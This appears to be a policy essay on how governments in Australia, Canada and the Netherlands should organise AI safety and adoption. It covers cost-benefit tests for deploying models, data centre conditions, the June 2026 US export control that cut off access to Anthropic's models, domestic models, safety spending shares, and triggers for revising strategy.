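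Australia's November 2026 plans divide the work further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would impose penalties, while the institute, which stays in the industry department, would assess the models. Separating these jobs from the Office of AI is sensible, because officials trying to attract a developer shouldn't decide whether to fine it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the testers would come from.

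The table shows how each owner would probably approach three decisions that both strategies claim.

| Owner | New model in public services | Data centres | Domestic models | Likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry or digital ministry | Wants it in use early | Offers fast approval | Backs companies that could export | Backup plans, harm to outsiders |
| Security agencies | Limits it to vetted suppliers and staff | Ask who owns the site and who can enter | Want a model for secret work | Accidents, public information |
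| Centre of government | Follows the prime minister's priorities | Weighs investment against electricity bills | Likes projects with national prestige | Whatever isn't urgent this month |

For most countries, the best arrangement is to put a senior official at the centre of government, with a few staff, in charge of the safety strategy, leave the AI adoption strategy with the industry ministry, and give the testers a budget that neither can cut during the year. A small country could manage with three people. The main weakness is that a new prime minister may lose interest. A legal duty to report to parliament every year would make it harder to let the post lapse.

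The official also needs a procedure for disputes. For example, the two sides could have two weeks to put their advice in writing, and a committee under the centre of government could have another two weeks to decide. If the committee missed its deadline, a step that the government can easily reverse would go ahead on a small scale, and one that it can't reverse would wait. Neither side could then win by delaying. The committee should publish its reasons unless they would help an attacker.

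### A new frontier model in public services

Delaying an AI system can also lead to deaths. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses a system called CHARTWatch to warn staff hours before a patient's condition worsens. The Government of Canada cites a study in which unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital started using it. CHARTWatch isn't a frontier model, but a safety official who delayed a similar system for six months would be accountable for the patients it could have helped.

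Let G be the gain from the model per month, m the months of testing, and K the cost of the test. Let f be the chance that the model has a serious fault, d the chance that the test finds it, and L the loss that finding it would prevent. Waiting for the result is worthwhile if

f × d × L > m × G + K

Suppose a new model would save a benefits agency $2 million a month, and testing it first would take two months and cost $500,000. With the lost savings, waiting for the test would cost $4.5 million. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $80 million, and the test would find it four times out of five, the test prevents an expected loss of $6.4 million, so the agency should wait. If the fault would cost $40 million, the test prevents an expected loss of only $3.2 million, and the agency shouldn't hold up the whole launch for it.

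Limited use during testing is often better than either waiting or going ahead. The agency could let staff use the model for drafts that they check themselves, while the testers examine whether it can safely decide cases. If the agency gets half the savings during the test, the total cost falls to $2.5 million, and the test is worthwhile even in the second case.

The agency has a reason to exaggerate G, and the safety official has a reason to exaggerate f and L, so the finance ministry should check all three. The approval should expire when the supplier replaces the model, since the test results may not apply to the new version.

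### Terms for data centres

Australia's main terms for large data centres concern electricity and water. Prime Minister Albanese wants new centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. He and two ministers also announced that these centres would have to reduce their power use when the grid needs it. This protects households, but a hospital's AI system that runs in one of the centres could stop working during a heatwave, when the hospital is busiest. The terms should therefore identify the essential services that keep their power.

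The Australian government also gives a safety reason for attracting AI training. It believes that local training would give the authorities more "access and influence" with frontier companies, according to Information Age, and PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper, lists security and safety among the benefits. A building doesn't create that influence by itself. A company could train a model in Australia and show it to nobody. The government would have to make approval depend on conditions such as these:

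- the safety institute can test models trained on the site before their release;
- the company reports incidents involving them within a day;
- inspectors can check how the company protects the models against theft.

Albanese argued that the government must set its terms before companies build, because it can't reopen negotiations afterwards. That is mostly right. A government could tighten the rules later, since a finished data centre can't leave the country, but the next investor would notice, and the company could train its next model elsewhere.

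A foreign company's data centre doesn't make a country independent. As Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* notes, American export law can determine who may use a model outside the United States. Canada wants computing capacity under its own control for this reason. Its government is finalising partnerships for a proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15% of the 5.5 gigawatts it expects Canadian businesses to need. Most of the rest would come from large operators, many of them foreign.

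### The loss of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* notes that this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) from ASPI, an Australian defence and strategy think tank.

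Australia's security agencies and critical infrastructure defenders had gained access to an early version of Mythos only two weeks before the country lost access, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) describes how researchers, clinicians and analysts lost the models within hours, with no warning and no backup plan.

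*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable was available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. According to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*, Mythos returned only to selected American organisations, not to Australian agencies. The public therefore regained Fable before the people responsible for protecting essential services regained Mythos.

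The immediate damage was probably small. The Dutch news site IO+ pointed out in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the models had only just become available, so hardly any European company could have built its business on them. Many security experts also thought that other American and Chinese models could do similar work. If the order had come a year later, with the models running in hospitals and tax offices, it would have done far more harm.

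ASPI believes this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to the use of a frontier model, and not only to chips and other hardware. The next order could also be easier to carry out. In June, American customers lost access as well, which gave them a reason to complain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal briefing, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers learn to identify foreign users, Washington could cut off other countries without inconveniencing its own voters.

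At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would give allies access to advanced American models. This arrangement could help Australia, but countries outside such a group would need another solution.

### What Dutch ministers told parliament

On 31 August, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), answered parliament's questions about the episode. Aerdts confirmed that the Netherlands depends on American providers for the most advanced AI and that Europe has no model equal to Fable or Mythos. But the government thought the effect on Dutch business would be limited, because the controls had ended and good alternatives existed. Freely available models were also getting close to the best ones, partly because much of an AI system's ability comes from the software around the model. Aerdts warned that a similar decision in future could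 have a different effect.

Members of parliament also asked whether the state and the operators of essential services had an exit plan. Aerdts replied that this was mainly up to each operator. A cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August requires operators to have a continuity plan that covers risks such as the loss of a frontier model. The government advises operators but doesn't consider writing the plans its job.

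A national official has to read all the operators' plans together, because each operator knows its own systems best but can't see the others' plans. If seven hospitals all name the same company as their fallback, that company may be unable to serve them all at once.

The Dutch government would not discuss its analysis of risky dependencies in public, but offered to brief parliament confidentially. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of weak points would help anyone who wants to pressure the country. But a confidential briefing to parliament doesn't help a power company prepare, so the government should at least tell operators which suppliers it considers risky.

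Independence can itself reduce safety. Aerdts recommended restraint in using non-European models to search for software flaws, because this creates dependence, but acknowledged in the same answers that companies without advanced models may in time become less able to find and fix their own weaknesses. An operator could reduce this problem by searching with the best model available and keeping a second tool that can do most of the work if the first becomes unavailable.

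### Whether domestic models reduce risk or add to it

Several governments want their own AI models. The Canadian government thinks dependence on foreign models could expose the country to pressure, especially in defence and sensitive government work. It will support Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments, and research into models with safety as a central design goal. France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private body to develop frontier AI, and the Dutch government has said it is interested in joining under certain conditions.

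A country with a domestic model faces less risk that a foreign government will switch the model off. Its testers can examine the model during development, and its courts can act against the company that builds it. The model may also handle local languages and laws better.

It also adds risks. The country gains another powerful model that somebody might steal or misuse, and another developer to supervise. A company that is behind its foreign rivals may spend less on safeguards to catch up. The state may also be lenient with a company it has funded. Canada's new CAN$500 million Tech Growth Fund can buy shares in AI firms, so the government could profit from a model that its own safety institute thinks the company should delay. A domestic model does not end dependence on other countries either, since Canada still relies on foreign factories for its AI chips.

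The cost of a domestic frontier model is also hard to justify by the risk of another interruption alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a foreign model costs a country's essential services $5 million a day, and a 19-day interruption happens once every five years. The expected loss is $19 million a year. A second supplier and a freely available model on local servers might cost $4 million a year and prevent 80% of that loss, or about $15 million. A domestic frontier model that costs $300 million a year could prevent at most the remaining $4 million. The gap between cost and benefit is so large that the case for a domestic model has to rest on something else, such as defence or new industry.

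A longer cut-off would strengthen the case. At the same daily loss, a full year without foreign models would cost $1.8 billion. Even with a 5% chance of this every year, the expected annual loss would be about $91 million, well below $300 million. If a government put the chance at 20%, the expected loss would exceed $300 million, and its own model would be worth the cost, provided it could do the work of the foreign ones.

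For most adopter countries, tested fallbacks should come first. The two suppliers shouldn't both be American, because a single US government order could apply to both. A freely available model needs local people who can run it and check it for hidden faults. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* suggests also spending public money on specialised models for local problems such as bushfires, health care and the Great Barrier Reef. These models cost much less than a frontier model and add few of the risks, though they wouldn't replace a frontier model.

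### How to compare spending

Canada's strategy came with at least CAN$2 billion in new investment, according to the news site Western Standard. The AI Safety Institute gets CAN$50 million of that, or at most 2.5%. Fourteen times as much, CAN$700 million, goes to expanding a fund that gives smaller companies access to computing power.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. The University of Georgia's *Canada’s new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* puts the total at more than CAN$2.3 billion. The first four rows of the table use announced sums, and the last row is hypothetical.

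| What counts | Safety | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's new money and the lower total | CAN$50 million | CAN$2 billion | 2.5% |
| The same, with the higher total | CAN$50 million | CAN$2.3 billion | 2.2% |
| Lower total without the Tech Growth Fund, which may earn its money back | CAN$50 million | CAN$1.5 billion | 3.3% |
| Lower total plus the institute's original budget and CAN$2 billion in earlier computing investments | CAN$100 million | CAN$4.05 billion | 2.5% |
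| Lower total, if a fifth of the new computing money went to safety research | CAN$190 million | CAN$2 billion | 9.5% |

AIGS proposed something like the last row in 2024, when it asked for more than 20% of the original computing fund to go to frontier safety research. It also called the institute's first CAN$50 million insufficient and wanted more than CAN$500 million for safety and governance research.

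Even the best of these percentages is incomplete. The strategy gives no sums for AI standards, tools against fraud and cyberattacks, or work with frontier developers. The police, the cyber agency and the health ministry pay for safety work from their own budgets. On the adoption side, the total leaves out tax credits and loans for companies. Some spending serves both aims, such as a health database that helps researchers build AI systems and helps hospitals test them.

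The announced amounts also cover different periods, and for some the government hasn't specified a period. To compare them fairly, an analyst should convert every sum to a yearly figure, separate new money from old, keep loans and equity apart from grants, and list spending that serves both aims in its own column. Without these steps, Canada's 2.5% can't be compared with the security share of Britain's October package, which was more than half of a list of budget measures.

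There is no correct percentage of AI spending to devote to safety. Computing centres are expensive and incident lines are cheap, so a country could protect itself well with 5% or badly with 20%. Comparing what the next $10 million would achieve in each strategy is more useful, because it gives ministers a choice they can understand. For example, the money might pay for backup tests in 50 hospitals or increase a computing fund by 1%.

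### Measures of success

As a young bank clerk, Albanese had to persuade 20% of customers to give up their paper passbooks and use a cash machine. His employer could count each week how many had switched, but that count did not measure fraud or what customers did when the machine was broken.

Canada's target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 has the same advantage and weakness. It also depends on the definition of "use". The Government of Canada reports that only one in eight businesses has formally integrated AI into its operations, while nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI. A government under pressure could get much closer to 60% by counting experiments as use.

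A safety strategy can't set a target for attacks that never happened, so it has to measure preparation.

| Measure | What it shows | How it could mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to evaluate a new model | Whether advice arrives in time | Testers hurry and miss rare faults | Publish the number of test runs too |
| Share of essential services tested | How far preparation has spread | Officials test the easy ones first | Weight services by the people who depend on them |
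| Time to report an incident | Whether warnings travel | Incidents nobody notices don't count | Start the clock when the incident began |
| Recovery time in exercises | Whether backups work | Organisers choose easy scenarios | Let outsiders choose some, without warning |

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. In the Medicare case, it was five days from OpenAI's email but 88 days from the intrusion.

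Averages can also hide the worst cases. If nine hospitals recover from an exercise in two hours and the tenth takes 100 hours, the average is almost 12 hours, which is far from the recovery time of any of them. A government should publish the slowest result as well as the average, but leave out the hospital's name if publishing it would attract attackers.

The most tempting measure, the number of reported incidents, is also the easiest to misread because it can rise while the actual number falls. Suppose a country has 200 AI incidents one year and 10% are reported. The next year it has 150 and 30% are reported. Reports rise from 20 to 45, although the country is safer and its government is better informed. Ministers who promise fewer reported incidents give every agency a reason not to report them.

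Researchers can also score the strategies themselves. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use experts and text analysis to measure how strongly a policy emphasises five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. This could show a parliament that a plan presented as a safety strategy is mostly about industry. But they state that the method doesn't judge whether a policy works.

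An audit office outside the responsible ministries should collect the results. Otherwise the official who runs the safety strategy would be judging her own work, as economic ministries often do when they measure AI uptake.

### Events that should trigger a revision

The Canadian government promises to keep reviewing its strategy but gives no date or event that would require a change. Dutch members of parliament asked their government what deadline it used for correcting its course on AI. Aerdts replied that it had none, because exact predictions are uncertain in a field that changes so quickly. That is a good reason to tie revisions to events as well as dates. A safety strategy could require a review when:

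- tests show that a model on the market has passed a danger threshold the government set in advance;
- essential services lose a model they use for more than 24 hours, whatever the reason;
- an AI incident interrupts an essential service, or an AI agent breaks into a government system;
- an exercise takes more than twice as long as planned;
- more than half of essential services come to rely on one AI supplier;
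- a foreign institute stops sharing its results or loses access to new models.

After each event, the responsible official should have to report within 30 days on whether the strategy needs to change. The official may conclude that it does not. If the government had to rewrite the strategy every time, officials would start looking for reasons to deny that an event had occurred.

The thresholds need some trial and error. If they trigger ten reviews a year, ministers will stop reading the reviews, and if they trigger none in three years, they are probably too high. The list should also include reasons to relax a measure. If a test has found nothing in two years and newer tests cover the same risk, the testers should drop it and use the time for something else.

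Reviews triggered by events will miss slow changes, such as a tax office that gradually stops employing people who can do the work without AI. The government therefore also needs a yearly review, timed to finish before the finance ministry sets the next budget.
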